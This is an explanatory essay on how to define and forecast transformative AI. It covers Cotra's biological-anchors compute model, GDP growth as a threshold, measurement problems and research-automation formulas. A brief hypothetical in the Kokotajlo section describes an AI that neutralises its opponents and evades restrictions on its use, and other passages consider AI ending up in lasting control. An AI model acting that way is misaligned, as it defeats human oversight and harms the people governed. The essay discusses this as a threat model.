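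Virtual workers, however many, might not be enough. They can write software, audit accounts and design a bridge, but they cannot pour the concrete. Epoch AI's *Consequences of automating remote work* treats the economic effect of automating only remote work as an open question that needs separate analysis, because robotics has progressed more slowly than AI on cognitive tasks.

A simple example shows how physical work could hold growth back. Suppose a third of all workers do remote work, two thirds do physical work, and every product needs both kinds in fixed proportions. AI then supplies unlimited remote work for almost nothing. The former remote workers move into physical jobs, so the physical workforce grows by half, and output can too. Spread over four years, that is a gain of about 11% a year. Growth then stops, even if AI adds a billion more virtual workers, because there are no more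 remote workers to move into physical jobs.

The example is deliberately pessimistic. Real firms can often substitute one kind of work for another, and virtual workers could invent better robots, which would relieve the shortage of physical labor. Trammell and Korinek consider automated research as well as automated production, and conclude that it would accelerate growth. If this happened quickly, Cotra's virtual worker could be sufficient after all. But the tenfold growth would come from machines that the virtual workers helped to invent, and only after people had built them.

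Cotra also assumed a single model, although her definition allows a collection of programs. This tends to make the forecast late, because narrower systems might transform the economy first. Epoch AI therefore calls the year for a single big model a "soft upper bound" on the year for transformative AI by any route.

Cotra also asked what would be transformative if somebody trained it *today*, in 2020. That sets a convenient fixed target, but the model that would have transformed the world of 2020 isn't necessarily the one that will transform the world when it arrives. By 2045, weaker AI may have taken over much of the work that a remote worker did in 2020, so a virtual human that arrived then would have less left to automate and might add little to growth. Alternatively, the weaker systems may already have raised growth to 10%, in which case a smaller increase would take it past the threshold.

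### The computing bill

Cotra then estimated how much computation training such a model would take. The unit is the FLOP (floating-point operation), one step of arithmetic such as multiplying two numbers. She began with her colleague Joe Carlsmith's central estimate that the human brain does the equivalent of about 10^15 FLOP per second.

She told Filan that she made two adjustments to this. A transformative model might be ten times smaller than the brain, because it need not do everything a brain does. But human designs tend to be less efficient than natural ones (cameras, for example, are less efficient than eyes), and she guessed that this would make the model about a hundred times larger. Together, the adjustments give a model ten times the size of the brain, running at about 10^16 FLOP per second.

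Training costs far more than running. For her main estimates, Cotra used the formula

training FLOP = *F* × *H* × *K P*^α

*F* is the computation the model does per "subjective second", the time it takes to process what a person would process in one second (for a language model, three or four words). *H* is the horizon length, which is roughly how many subjective seconds it takes to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse. *K P*^α is the number of trials of that length the model needs, which grows with *P*, the number of parameters (adjustable values) in the model. Cotra estimated the constants *K* and α from machine-learning theory and existing systems.

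Cotra called the horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty. Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI* illustrates the problem with essay writing. If a model must write a whole essay before it gets any feedback, a million attempts take a great deal of compute. If it can learn by writing one good next sentence a million times, training takes much less, and the model can still produce an essay by repeating the shorter task. Nobody knew whether the work that matters most, such as original science, can be split into short tasks in the same way.

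Cotra therefore weighted six "biological anchors", each a different guess at how much computation the job would take. Epoch AI summarises them as follows.

| Anchor | Basis for the estimate | Central estimate (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation by one brain from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Brain-scale model; up to about 17 minutes per trial | 10^32 | 15% |
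| Genome | Brain-scale computation, with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Brain-scale model; 17 minutes to 12 days per trial | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | Brain-scale model; 12 days to 32 years per trial | 10^37 | 20% |
| Evolution | Computation by all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

Cotra kept the remaining 10% for the possibility that all of these are much too low. The figures are for the methods of 2020.

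Epoch AI suspected that the forecast depended mostly on the anchors, and that Cotra would have used the same ones under a somewhat different definition of transformative AI. This is plausible for the list of anchors, since none of them refers to GDP, but less plausible for their weights. Cotra thought that short-horizon models could automate, or make much more efficient, over 5% of economically valuable human work, including customer service, routine coding and much of what assistants do. She still gave the short horizon only half the weight of the medium one. One of her reasons for taking long horizons seriously was that a transformative impact might require abilities that natural selection shaped over generations lasting many years.

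A less demanding definition would justify more weight on the short horizon, which could change the forecast date. The long-horizon estimate is 100,000 times the short-horizon one. Cotra assumed that the price of computation would halve about every two and a half years, that better algorithms would halve the amount needed every two to three years, and that spending would double every two years after 2025. If all three trends continue, closing the gap takes about 13 years. If spending has stopped growing, it takes about 21. The definition can therefore shift the forecast by more than a decade, even though the growth rate of 20–30% is not part of the calculation.

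### From an affordable model to a date

In a final substitution, Cotra treats the year the computation becomes affordable as the year transformative AI arrives. By Karnofsky's rough estimate, training a model ten times the size of the brain on tasks that take days, weeks or months would have cost about a million trillion dollars in 2021, far more than all the wealth in the world. The forecast date is when this falling cost meets the rising amount that AI developers can spend.

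If a developer can eventually spend $1 trillion, the cost has to fall by a factor of a million, which takes about 20 halvings. If cheaper hardware and better algorithms each halve the cost every two and a half years, together they halve it every 15 months, and 20 halvings take 25 years. That gives a date in the mid-2040s. With half the budget, the date would be 15 months later. Cotra's actual model uses more conservative assumptions in several ways. For example, it caps spending on a training run at 1% of the GDP of the largest country, and hardware prices level off after falling by a factor of a million.

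Someone who can afford the computation may still be unable to build the model. Karnofsky points out that a developer also has to hire researchers, run experiments and, perhaps hardest of all, give the AI a huge number of attempts at the right task. A laboratory could own enough chips to train an AI scientist but have no way to give it ten million research projects to practise on. Transformative AI would then arrive later than forecast.

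Transformative AI could arrive earlier if developers find much more efficient methods. AI that is too weak to be transformative might also earn enough money, or improve chips enough, to bring the big training run forward. Karnofsky thought that, considered purely as an argument, the report was more likely to give dates that were too late than too early. He still settled on dates similar to Cotra's, partly because he preferred to be cautious about such claims.

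Filan asked Cotra whether the errors from using a proxy were small compared with the uncertainty in her model. She thought they were considerable but smaller, because the model's estimates of the computation needed already spanned about 22 orders of magnitude. This is a fair defence of the proxy for estimating roughly when transformative AI might arrive, but it is less useful against a bias in one direction. If training data always take five years longer to arrange than the computation takes to buy, the whole distribution is five years too early, however wide it is.

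The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) asked superforecasters and subject experts about dangers to humanity, including questions that corresponded to some of Cotra's inputs. According to *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, putting their answers into her model gives earlier dates for transformative AI than they themselves expected. They may have doubted that transformative AI would follow once someone could afford the computation. They may also have disagreed with parts of the model that the tournament did not ask about, or given inconsistent answers, so the gap does not show which step, if any, they rejected.

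Cotra's model gives a probability of about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100, with a median of 2052, which she rounded to 2050. Karnofsky says readers can roughly treat these figures as the probability that someone has developed transformative AI by a given year, with some additional nuance. Strictly, the median is the year by which there is an even chance that a project could afford to train one particular kind of model. If such a model became affordable in 2050 and took two years to train, and businesses then took ten years to reorganise around it, 20–30% growth would arrive in 2062. The forecast would have been right, but anyone judging it by GDP would have thought for twelve years that it had failed. Other readers have substituted a different event. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, for example, which argues that the 2050s are too late, describes the prediction as a timeline for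 AGI.

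## Could AI transform the world without GDP growing ten times faster?

The delay between the arrival of transformative AI and any rise in economic growth matters most if something irreversible can happen in the meantime. The researcher Daniel Kokotajlo thinks it can, and in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, he argues that world output is only loosely connected to what AI forecasters should care about.

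### Losing control before the economy speeds up

Kokotajlo thinks forecasters should care about the point of no return, the time after which people have lost most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. He expects this to be more a period of gradually shrinking influence than a single day. It could begin when somebody deploys a dangerous system, or years earlier if weaker AI has already sent events in a bad direction.

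Faster growth and a point of no return would both be effects of AI, and each would come some time after the abilities that cause it:

date of faster growth = date of the abilities that raise growth + time to deploy them

date of no return = date of the abilities that threaten control + time for them to take effect

The point of no return and faster GDP growth need not come at the same time. Suppose AI that can manipulate voters and officials arrives in 2030 and does its damage within two years, while robots that can build houses arrive in 2031 and take eight years to spread. The point of no return then comes in 2032 and faster growth in 2039. If AI instead masters office work early and stays bad at manipulation, growth comes first. Kokotajlo thinks the point of no return will probably come before the growth, but his main claim is the weaker one that anyone who expects them together has to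 show that the abilities are closely related and that the delays before they take effect are similar, which he doubts anyone can do.

Kokotajlo illustrates the problem with an AI that matches or exceeds people at persuasion and science but costs $10,000 per hour of thought. Running one copy continuously for a year would cost about $88 million. That is too expensive for companies to use it for routine work such as answering customers' emails, but a government could afford several copies. In his story, the AI is clever enough to neutralise its opponents, and the point of no return passes while the economy is still growing normally. Growth speeds up only later, as the cost falls and the AI gets around the restrictions on its use.

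Kokotajlo's historical precedent is European conquest. By 1700, he writes, European powers directly ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and their ships dominated the oceans. World output was still on roughly the path it had followed since antiquity, and he dates the clear rise in its growth to about 1850. In 1000 AD it was uncertain which culture, if any, would come to dominate the world, but he thinks that by 1700 the answer was fairly clear and other peoples could do little to change it.

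The precedent does show why world output is a poor measure of power. World output is a total, so it doesn't rise when one empire seizes another's silver mines. But 1700 is an early date for the point of no return. The Mughal and Qing empires were then among the most powerful states in the world. Britain began its conquest of India in the 1750s, and European armies took most of Africa in the late nineteenth century, with steamships and machine guns from industrial factories. The point of no return came long before growth accelerated for the Aztecs, but it may have come during or after the acceleration for much of Africa and Asia. Kokotajlo himself warns against relying heavily on such analogies.

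Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, discussed the essay with Kokotajlo but still expected world growth to accelerate before the point of no return. By Kokotajlo's account, one of his reasons was that AI products will have much shorter development cycles than earlier products. A new car model takes years to design and needs a new production line, whereas a company can release a new AI model to all its customers in a day. If businesses can put each generation of AI to work within months, that generation will have time to speed up the economy before a much better one replaces it.

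Short development cycles make this more plausible for software than for physical goods. World output cannot grow 20% a year for long without much more electricity, transport and construction. So Christiano's case also requires either that AI soon speeds up physical work or that dangerous abilities arrive late enough for construction to catch up.

The disagreement affects what people should expect to see. Christiano is associated with a test for a slow "takeoff", meaning a gradual passage from useful AI to AI far beyond human ability. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a full four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, just under Cotra's threshold. On Christiano's view, people would probably live through a period of obviously abnormal growth while they could still influence the outcome. Kokotajlo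 allows for that future, but also for people losing control while growth is 3%, or for growth jumping from 3% to 300% without stopping at 30%.

Kokotajlo's view permits either order, so ordinary growth figures can hardly count against it. Christiano's view makes a riskier prediction and is more useful if true, because people would have a warning sign. But mistakenly holding it would be dangerous, because the evidence against it would arrive together with the disaster.

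The two views also support different forecasts from the same data. In an essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Kokotajlo says he sometimes hears the argument that transformative AI must be at least five years away because AI would otherwise already be raising world output a little. That inference is reasonable if growth has to come first and build up gradually. If it doesn't, the absence of faster growth is much weaker evidence about how long people have left to act.

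### Lasting change at 1% a year

AI might also transform the world without growth ever accelerating. Karnofsky's 2021 critic, who doubted that transformative AI was a clear concept, imagined the world economy growing by only 1% a year for another 150 years. He thought AI could still end up in lasting control of the future, or fix in place values that people would now reject. This might happen without a coup if companies, and then courts and ministries, handed one decision after another to AI until nobody could take them back.

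An economy growing 1% a year would be about 4.4 times as large after 150 years. At 20% a year, it would reach that size in a little over eight years. Only the second case meets the growth-based definition, although the same machines could end up in charge in both. Under a broad reading of Cotra's footnote on GDP, the slow case would also qualify.

A change over 150 years gives five generations time to notice and respond, so it is less urgent for a funder than a change over eight years. That affects the funder's priorities, not whether the change counts as transformative. The 2016 comparison with the Industrial Revolution did not require speed, and Muehlhauser's chart of that revolution's effects covers two centuries.

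Even very large economic gains can fail the threshold if they come slowly. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, estimate what happens when AI does most tasks almost for free and all the remaining resources move to the tasks it cannot do. Output rises by a factor of

*f*^((1 − *ρ*)/*ρ*)

where *f* is the share of tasks that AI cannot cheaply automate and *ρ* describes how well one task can substitute for another. A more negative *ρ* means that the remaining tasks hold output back more. With *f* = 0.1 and *ρ* = −1, which lies within the range that economists have estimated for substitution between capital and labour, output rises a hundredfold. Spread over 20 years, that is growth of 26% a year. Over 50 years it is under 10%, and over a century it is less than 5%. A forecaster who uses Cotra's number as a test of measured growth would call the first case transformative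 and the other two not, although people end up a hundred times as productive in all three.

### Adoption costs and the productivity J-curve

A powerful technology can make growth look worse in its early years. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes inventions like the light bulb from general-purpose technologies. The light bulb raised productivity growth only until most buildings had one. A general-purpose technology spreads widely and leads to many further inventions, so its effect on growth lasts longer, but businesses usually have to reorganise first. Steam-powered factories arranged their machines around a central drive shaft, and owners got much of the benefit of electric motors only after redesigning the building.

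Suppose a firm with 100 employees makes 100 units of output a year. It buys AI software, and for two years ten of the employees redesign procedures, tidy up old records and train their colleagues. Output falls to 90 with the same number of employees, so measured productivity drops by 10%. The ten employees are doing valuable work by preparing the firm to use AI, but the national accounts mostly leave out this kind of investment. In the third year they return to ordinary work and output rises to 130. Measured productivity rises by 44%, which overstates the software's contribution that year because the increase is partly a return on two years of unrecorded preparation.

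Economists call this pattern the productivity J-curve, because a graph of measured productivity dips before it rises. In an economy growing at 3%, moving an extra 1% of all work into preparation each year would lower measured growth to about 2% for as long as the shift continued. A forecaster who saw growth slow during a rush to adopt AI might conclude that AI was a disappointment.

However, the J-curve could not hide explosive growth for long. If true output grew by 20% a year and measured output by 3%, unrecorded preparation would have to make up about 14% of everything people produced after one year and 46% after four. The J-curve is more likely to add a few years of apparent stagnation at first.

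It is uncertain how long the whole delay might last. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) lists the assumptions behind a number of published forecasts, including one by Goldman Sachs, which assumed that productivity booms start about 20 years after a breakthrough, when around half of businesses have adopted the technology. That may be too slow for AI, since firms already own the computers they would use it on, but this figure and the slow spread of electricity both give little support to the idea that growth would respond within a year or two.

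### Regulation

Laws could keep growth low for longer than the cost of reorganising firms would. In *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* (The Gradient), Arjun Ramani and Zhengdong Wang argue that social and political barriers often stop people from using technology that already exists. The London Underground still employs train drivers, for example, although the technology to replace at least part of their work is decades old. They point out that housing, energy, transport and healthcare, which combine heavy regulation with complicated physical work, make up over a third of US GDP.

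Erdil and Besiroglu take seriously the objection that regulation could prevent explosive growth, but they think this is unlikely. Governments would have to keep restrictions in place for decades, possibly worldwide, even though each could gain enormous wealth and military power by lifting its own. A government can find a data centre that uses as much power as a city, but enforcement would get harder as better algorithms and cheaper chips eventually let smaller groups train the same AI. Erdil and Besiroglu compare the likely result to nuclear arms control, which has slowed the spread of weapons without stopping it.

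They also cite Britain's attempt to keep its industrial technology at home. From the 1780s to the 1840s, the law prohibited skilled workers from emigrating and manufacturers from exporting certain machines. Smugglers took out workers, machines and blueprints anyway, and Parliament repealed the rules once they seemed futile. This is good evidence that it is hard to keep a profitable technology inside one country. It is weaker evidence about whether a country can restrict a technology within its own borders, as a ban on AI doctors would.

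Cunningham cites an International Monetary Fund study of ordinary regulation, which found that rules on occupations, AI safety and data privacy could together cut Europe's productivity gains from AI by over 30% if they halved AI's usefulness in the work they cover. A 30% cut would not necessarily rule out explosive growth. If AI would otherwise have raised growth from 3% to 30%, losing 30% of the increase would leave growth at about 22%. But the study considered gains of around 1% over five years, and governments might respond far more strictly to AI that threatened to replace most of the workforce.

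Regulation can make growth and transformation diverge only if it blocks one more than the other. The Gradient's essay argues that it would not, because an uncontrollable AI would have to overcome the same obstacles as an economic transformation. Some obstacles do apply to both. An AI that makes too many mistakes to run a warehouse would probably also fail to run a conspiracy, and either task might require robots that do not yet exist.

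Some obstacles to economic growth would not stop AI from transforming the world in other ways. A hospital that wants to replace its nurses with AI needs a change in the law, the trust of its patients and a machine that can safely lift them out of bed. A secret police force that wants to read every citizen's messages needs none of these, and may be able to exempt itself from the law. Governments could therefore keep AI out of hospitals and schools, and so keep growth low, while using it to make themselves impossible to remove. Cotra's condition about full deployment covers part of this problem, but not the case where AI that is useful for surveillance could not have raised growth much even if fully deployed.

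### How real GDP adds up different goods

Measured growth can stay modest even when people use AI widely and produce far more with it. To calculate real GDP, statisticians have to combine quantities of different goods and services, such as bread, haircuts and software. *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth* (Trammell, 2025) explains the standard method. The growth rate of real GDP at any given time is the average of the growth rates of all goods, weighted by each good's share of total spending. If people spend 20% of their money on food, a 1% increase in the quantity of food adds 0.2% to real GDP.

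Consider an economy in which AI increases one sector's output a hundredfold in ten years, which is about 58% a year, while everything else grows by 2% a year. If the sector's share of spending stays at *s*, the economy multiplies each year by

1.585^*s* × 1.02^(1 − *s*)

where 1.585 is the tenth root of 100. The exponents appear because the weighted average applies continuously and the growth compounds. (Averaging the yearly percentages directly would give somewhat higher figures.)

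| Sector's share of spending | Growth of the whole economy | Size after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | about 3% a year | 1.3 times as large |
| 20% | about 11% a year | 2.9 times as large |
| 37% | about 20% a year | 6.2 times as large |
| 55% | about 30% a year | 13.8 times as large |

Every row assumes the same hundredfold increase in one sector. If the sector has 2% of spending, the increase would be almost invisible in world growth, and even with 20% of spending, growth would fall well short of Cotra's threshold. World growth would reach 20% only if people kept spending more than a third of their money on the sector.

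AI could transform the world without GDP growing ten times faster. If AI makes a good abundant, its price usually falls, and people can buy all they want while spending less. Suppose one kind of good becomes a hundred times as plentiful over ten years, while its share of spending falls steadily from 20% to 2%. If total spending in dollars stays constant, the good's price falls to a thousandth of what it was. GDP growth starts at about 11% a year, averages 7%, and ends at about 3%, which is an ordinary rate.

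Economists associate this effect with William Baumol, who observed in the 1960s that the sectors which improve slowest can hold back the whole economy. The Gradient's essay imagines an economy that writes think-pieces and constructs buildings, and says that making writing a hundred times faster might only double its size. It is easy to see how. Suppose half of the workers write, half build, and people want the two products in fixed proportions. One unit of each originally takes half a unit of labour for writing and half for building. Afterwards it takes 0.005 for writing and still 0.5 for building, so the same workforce can produce

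1 / 0.505 ≈ 1.98

times as much. Almost everyone now works in construction, and writing takes up only 1% of all labour.

The same arithmetic applies to a single worker. In *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory*, Cunningham (2026) asks how much more someone produces when a language model speeds up tasks that take a given share of their time. He points out that the answer can depend on whether one measures that share before or after the person starts using AI. Take a programmer who spends 20% of the week writing code and becomes ten times faster at it. If each project needs the same mix of coding and meetings as before, a week's work now takes 82% of a week, and output rises by 22%. If the programmer takes on more code-heavy work, so that coding still fills 20% of the week, output rises by about 58% under a standard assumption about how tasks combine. Multiplying the 20% share by the 900% increase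 in speed gives a gain of 180%, which is too high in both cases.

This partly explains how users can report dramatic gains while national statistics look ordinary. Windfall Trust's *Brief #11* notes that individual developers report working five to ten times faster with coding agents, while AI has so far had little visible effect on the overall economy. It describes work by Cunningham and a colleague on why people overestimate AI's effect on productivity. The philosopher Toby Ord has criticised the assumptions behind that work, and the two economists reply that their main conclusion also holds under broader assumptions.

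The same weights apply to sectors that regulation keeps from changing. Suppose housing, energy, transport and healthcare take a third of spending and grow at 2%, while AI makes everything else grow at 30%. The whole economy then grows at about 20%. As other goods become cheap, people are likely to spend more of their income on houses and medical care. Once the slow sectors take two thirds of spending, growth falls to about 11%, even though AI is still increasing output in most industries as fast as before.

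### Collapsing prices, free goods and new goods

AI already shows how a sector can expand enormously while its share of spending stays small. Korinek and McKelvey, in *Measuring the AI economy*, estimate that US spending on AI computing grew by over 140% a year in 2024 and 2025, while quality-adjusted AI output grew by over 2,000% a year. Spending therefore multiplied by about 2.4 each year and output by about 21, which implies that the cost of a given amount of AI fell by almost 90% a year. In a passage quoted in Conversable Economist's *Is GDP Failing to Capture AI* (2026), they compare this with semiconductors, which improved for decades but remained a modest share of GDP because the price of a given level of performance fell so fast.

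The 2,000% figure depends on a quality adjustment, which economists call hedonic. If a new chip costs the same as the old one and runs twice as fast, a statistician can treat the price of computing as having halved and the quantity as doubled. It is much less clear what it means for one AI model to provide twice as much as another. Conversable Economist cautions that GDP measures market transactions, which depend on what buyers want as well as on what technology can supply. A model that solves harder physics problems may be no more useful to someone who wants help with a cover letter.

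A more familiar problem is that GDP leaves out goods without a price. A free chatbot that replaces a paid tutor can lower GDP. *The Progression of "Free" Digital Content to AI*, a paper on the US Bureau of Economic Analysis's website, values free content as a barter transaction, in which people receive media or information in exchange for exposure to advertising and marketing. Counting this content would have added 0.04 percentage points a year to US growth between 1929 and 1995, 0.09 points between 1995 and 2022, and 0.22 points between 2022 and 2025. The correction has more than doubled in the period of generative AI, but it is still far smaller than the gap of 17 to 27 points between present growth and Cotra's threshold.

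Another estimate of what the statistics miss is also small by that standard. Goldman Sachs economists calculated that AI had added $160 billion to "true GDP" in the United States since ChatGPT launched in 2022, most of it absent from the official figures (Fortune, 2025). That is about half a percent of one year's US output, so measurement error cannot be hiding explosive growth at present. Coyle and Poquiz (2025), in *Making AI Count*, nevertheless expect that signs of transformation will be hard to see in current statistics, and the errors could grow as AI does more of the work that people now pay for.

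Better surveys could fix some of this. Researchers on the GDP-B project ask people how much money they would accept to give up a free product, and use the answers to estimate its value. Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, agrees that such surveys could in principle solve the usual problem of valuing new and free goods. But he argues that GDP has a deeper flaw that would remain even if statisticians knew every price and quantity.

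The standard method of measuring real GDP growth works well if everyone has the same tastes and richer people buy the same things as poorer people, only more of them. In practice, the mix of things people buy changes with income. A millionaire, for example, does not eat a hundred times as much bread as a shop assistant. Real GDP growth can then move in the opposite direction from how well off people are.

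In Trammell's example, an economy produces only food, and its output grows by 5% a year. Then somebody invents the string quartet, and the supply of performances settles into growth of 1% a year. People are better off, because they have music as well as all the food they would have had otherwise. But they already have plenty to eat, so they gradually shift their spending to concerts, and GDP growth falls from 5% towards 1%. If the quartets later disappear, GDP falls and ends up lower than if nobody had invented them, although people have the same amount of food in either case.

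AI could make people vastly richer in practical terms while GDP grows at an ordinary rate, because it might invent new goods faster than anyone can expand their production. Trammell compares the process to books. Anyone can now open as many digital copies of *The Canterbury Tales* as they like for free, so the supply of that book has grown enormously. GDP growth has not risen to match, because readers spend their money on new books, which are still scarce. If AI keeps creating desirable goods that are scarce at first, spending could keep shifting to the slow-growing part of the economy and hold down overall growth.

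Trammell does not think this is certain to happen. If robots can make everything, including more robots, simple models imply growth far above 30%, and he considers that argument powerful. He gives about a one in three chance that something scarce, such as natural resources, unspoiled beaches or human attention, permanently holds GDP back before growth has risen more than tenfold. Counting other reasons growth might stay within that limit, he puts the chance that it never exceeds ten times today's rate at 50%. Cotra set her threshold at exactly this multiple, so an economist who expects AI to automate everything can be close to undecided about whether measured growth will ever pass it.

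### The case for GDP

GDP still has practical advantages over the alternatives its critics propose. Governments publish it regularly, and economists can compare it with decades of earlier figures. Nobody publishes regular estimates of how close the world is to Kokotajlo's point of no return. Two people who disagree about whether AI has changed the world "profoundly" can also agree on how much the economy grew last year.

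GDP growth also reflects the whole economy, including work that nobody thought to test. The Gradient's essay defines transformative AI by its observed economic impact for this reason. Any list of tasks for evaluating AI might leave out the one that holds back the rest. If AI passes every medical exam but hospitals can't use it, growth figures will reflect the failure. The essay also notes that income per head in the world's leading economy has never grown faster than 3% a year over the long run, even with electricity, antibiotics and the internet, so growth several times faster would be very hard to dismiss as hype.

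World growth is also hard to fake. A company can train a model on questions that resemble a benchmark, but it cannot raise world output by 20% without supplying an enormous amount of something people buy. Governments sometimes exaggerate their growth, but if a country with a fifth of the world's output overstated its growth by five percentage points, the world figure would rise by only one point, and data on trade and electricity use might expose the exaggeration.

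Disagreements are easier to see when forecasters use the same measure. In Cunningham's table of forecasts, the economist Daron Acemoglu estimates that AI will add 0.07 percentage points to annual growth, while a model from Epoch AI puts the figure at 30 points, more than 400 times as much. If the forecasters had said only whether they expected AI to be "transformative", readers might have thought they disagreed about what the word means.

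Careful definitions can remove some of the remaining problems. Erdil and Besiroglu define explosive growth as a year in which real world output is more than 130% of its highest level in any previous year. Comparing output with its previous peak prevents a recovery from counting as explosive growth. If a war cut output by 40% and output then grew by 40%, it would still be 16% below where it started. They also require statistics at least as good as those of today's leading economies, with proper allowance for new products. This requirement guards against poor statistics, but it doesn't solve the problem in Trammell's string quartet example.

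Trammell accepts that GDP is a good guide for many comparisons. At any given time, people in countries with a higher GDP are almost always better off, and life in a given country is usually better in its richer decades. He objects to using GDP to compare possible futures, such as a 2046 with many new goods and a 2046 with few. He also tentatively accepts that GDP growth may be a reasonable measure of how fast the world *feels* like it is changing, if people give their attention to roughly the things they spend money on.

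## Can the term be defined by what AI does to science and technology?

Instead of GDP, forecasters could look at the inventions that make growth possible, which come earlier. People have to invent a machine before factories can use it, and many factories have to use it before output rises. Someone reading engineering journals could have noticed the change from electricity decades before it appeared in the national accounts.

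New technology also drove both transitions that the 2016 definition uses as examples. Farming was a new set of techniques, and steam engines, spinning machines and cheaper iron made the factories of the Industrial Revolution possible. A definition based on technology also avoids part of the problem Trammell raises with GDP, since a malaria vaccine is the same discovery whether people spend 2% or 20% of their income on medicine.

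Defining the term by AI's effect on science and technology would exclude some important cases, such as a government that uses AI surveillance to make itself impossible to remove. It would keep only one of the three descriptions in Karnofsky's 2016 definition, the one about AI scientists.

### PASTA and its feedback loop

In 2021 Karnofsky gave the name PASTA ("Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement") to AI that can essentially automate all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology. PASTA can be one system or a collection. Karnofsky expected a collection, in which some systems write papers or criticise designs, others learn to judge whether a paper is original and correct, and "manager" systems divide up the work. As in 2016, he thought something narrower than AGI could be enough.

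He believed PASTA would be transformative because of a feedback loop. At present, new ideas make people richer but do little to increase the number of people who can have further ideas. Computers help with research but cannot do all of it, so the number of human researchers limits its pace. PASTA would remove that limit. Its discoveries would include better and cheaper ways to run PASTA, making it affordable to run more copies, which would make more discoveries.

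A simple example shows how the loop could behave. Suppose a fixed budget pays for a million AI researchers, and in one year they halve the cost of running an AI researcher. The same budget then pays for two million. If the next halving takes the same amount of research, two million researchers finish it in six months, and four million finish the one after that in three. The whole series would take

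1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 2 years

although a shortage of chips or the laws of physics would stop it well before the end. If each halving takes twice as much research as the one before, the growing workforce only just keeps up, and the cost halves once a year. If each takes three times as much, the halvings take 1 year, 1.5 years, 2.25 years and so on. Progress then slows down, even though AI is doing all the work. Whether the loop is explosive therefore depends on how fast discoveries get harder to make, which the definition of PASTA doesn't specify.

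Karnofsky also argued from history that people should not treat steady growth as the default. On his blog, Cold Takes, he pointed out that growth has been fairly steady for a few generations but has accelerated greatly over longer periods, and that it cannot continue at this rate for another 10,000 years because the galaxy has too few atoms. (At 2% a year, the economy would become about 10^86 times as large.) He concluded that people should expect stagnation, explosion or collapse. This argument makes an explosion less outlandish but gives no reason to expect one over stagnation.

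### The missing amount

The critic who asked Karnofsky whether existing software already qualifies as transformative also objected to the definition of PASTA. It requires AI to automate the activities needed to "speed up" science, but does not specify by how much. A barely noticeable speed-up would satisfy it as well as a hundredfold one.

The critic thought full automation might arrive very gradually. Scientists once did their calculations, illustrations and simulations by hand, and a scientist from that time might say that computers have already automated the vast majority of the job. Science could go from 90% to 99% automated over years, with growth at rates people are used to. So even someone who considers fully automated science inevitable need not expect growth to explode.

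Karnofsky replied that some degree of automation would make scientific progress dramatically faster than it has ever been. He believed this, though he said it was not self-evident and his essays did not tightly prove it. He cited the feedback loop, projections of past growth in which population no longer limits the number of researchers, and the enormous effects particular technologies might have.

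The reply makes clear what Karnofsky expects, but the definition still has no threshold. He gave more than a 10% chance of something "PASTA-like enough to qualify as 'transformative AI'" by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. Whether something is PASTA-like "enough" again depends on the comparison with the Industrial Revolution, so anyone scoring the forecast would still have to decide how much faster science must become.

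### A bottleneck formula

One way to estimate the speed-up is to look at the work that AI leaves to people. Suppose AI takes over a fraction *f* of the time that a research project needs, does that part instantly and for free, and leaves the rest unchanged. A project that took one year now takes 1 − *f* years, so

speed-up = 1 / (1 − *f*)

Automating half of the work makes research twice as fast, automating 90% makes it ten times as fast, and automating 99% makes it a hundred times as fast. Computer engineers call this general principle Amdahl's law. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, has encountered it. As Claude writes more code, the time people need to review it has become the constraint.

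The formula seems to support Karnofsky, since the step from 90% to 99% makes research ten times faster. But the critic could still be right if the step is slow. A tenfold gain over 50 years is 4.7% a year. If discoveries get harder, so that research effort has to grow by 4% a year to keep progress steady, nearly all of that gain is used up. Over five years, the same gain is 58% a year, which harder discoveries seem much less likely to absorb. So they disagree partly about how long the last tenth of the work will take to automate.

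The formula also doesn't explain why past automation has not had a similar effect. An astronomer in 1900 might have spent 90% of her time on calculations that a computer now does in a second. Her successors could finish her projects ten times as fast, but they have moved on to projects that need billions of calculations, and they spend their days writing code and applying for telescope time. The formula gives the speed-up for a fixed list of old projects, not how much faster knowledge grows once scientists choose new ones.

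AI also takes time and costs money. If AI does its share *s* times faster than people, instead of instantly, the speed-up is

1 / (1 − *f* + *f* / *s*)

With *f* = 0.9 and *s* = 10, research becomes 5.3 times as fast, about half of what the simpler formula gives. Checking AI's work also reduces the gain. If AI does 90% of a project instantly but people need 5% of the original time to check the results, the project is finished 6.7 times as fast.

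The formula makes it easier to judge the effect of a single impressive result. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test in which the company's models rewrite the code that trains a small AI model to make it run faster. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. These figures measure how fast the finished code runs, rather than how fast research proceeds. If AI also made one research step 52 times faster, and that step took up 10% of researchers' time, the whole project would be only 11% faster.

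Some delays don't involve human work. Suppose developing a new drug takes five years of researchers' work and five years of waiting for trial results. AI that automates all of the researchers' work would be PASTA for drug development, but new drugs would arrive only twice as fast. The formula also leaves out ways AI could do better, such as choosing drugs that are less likely to fail, replacing some trials with simulations, or having ideas that no human would ever have had.

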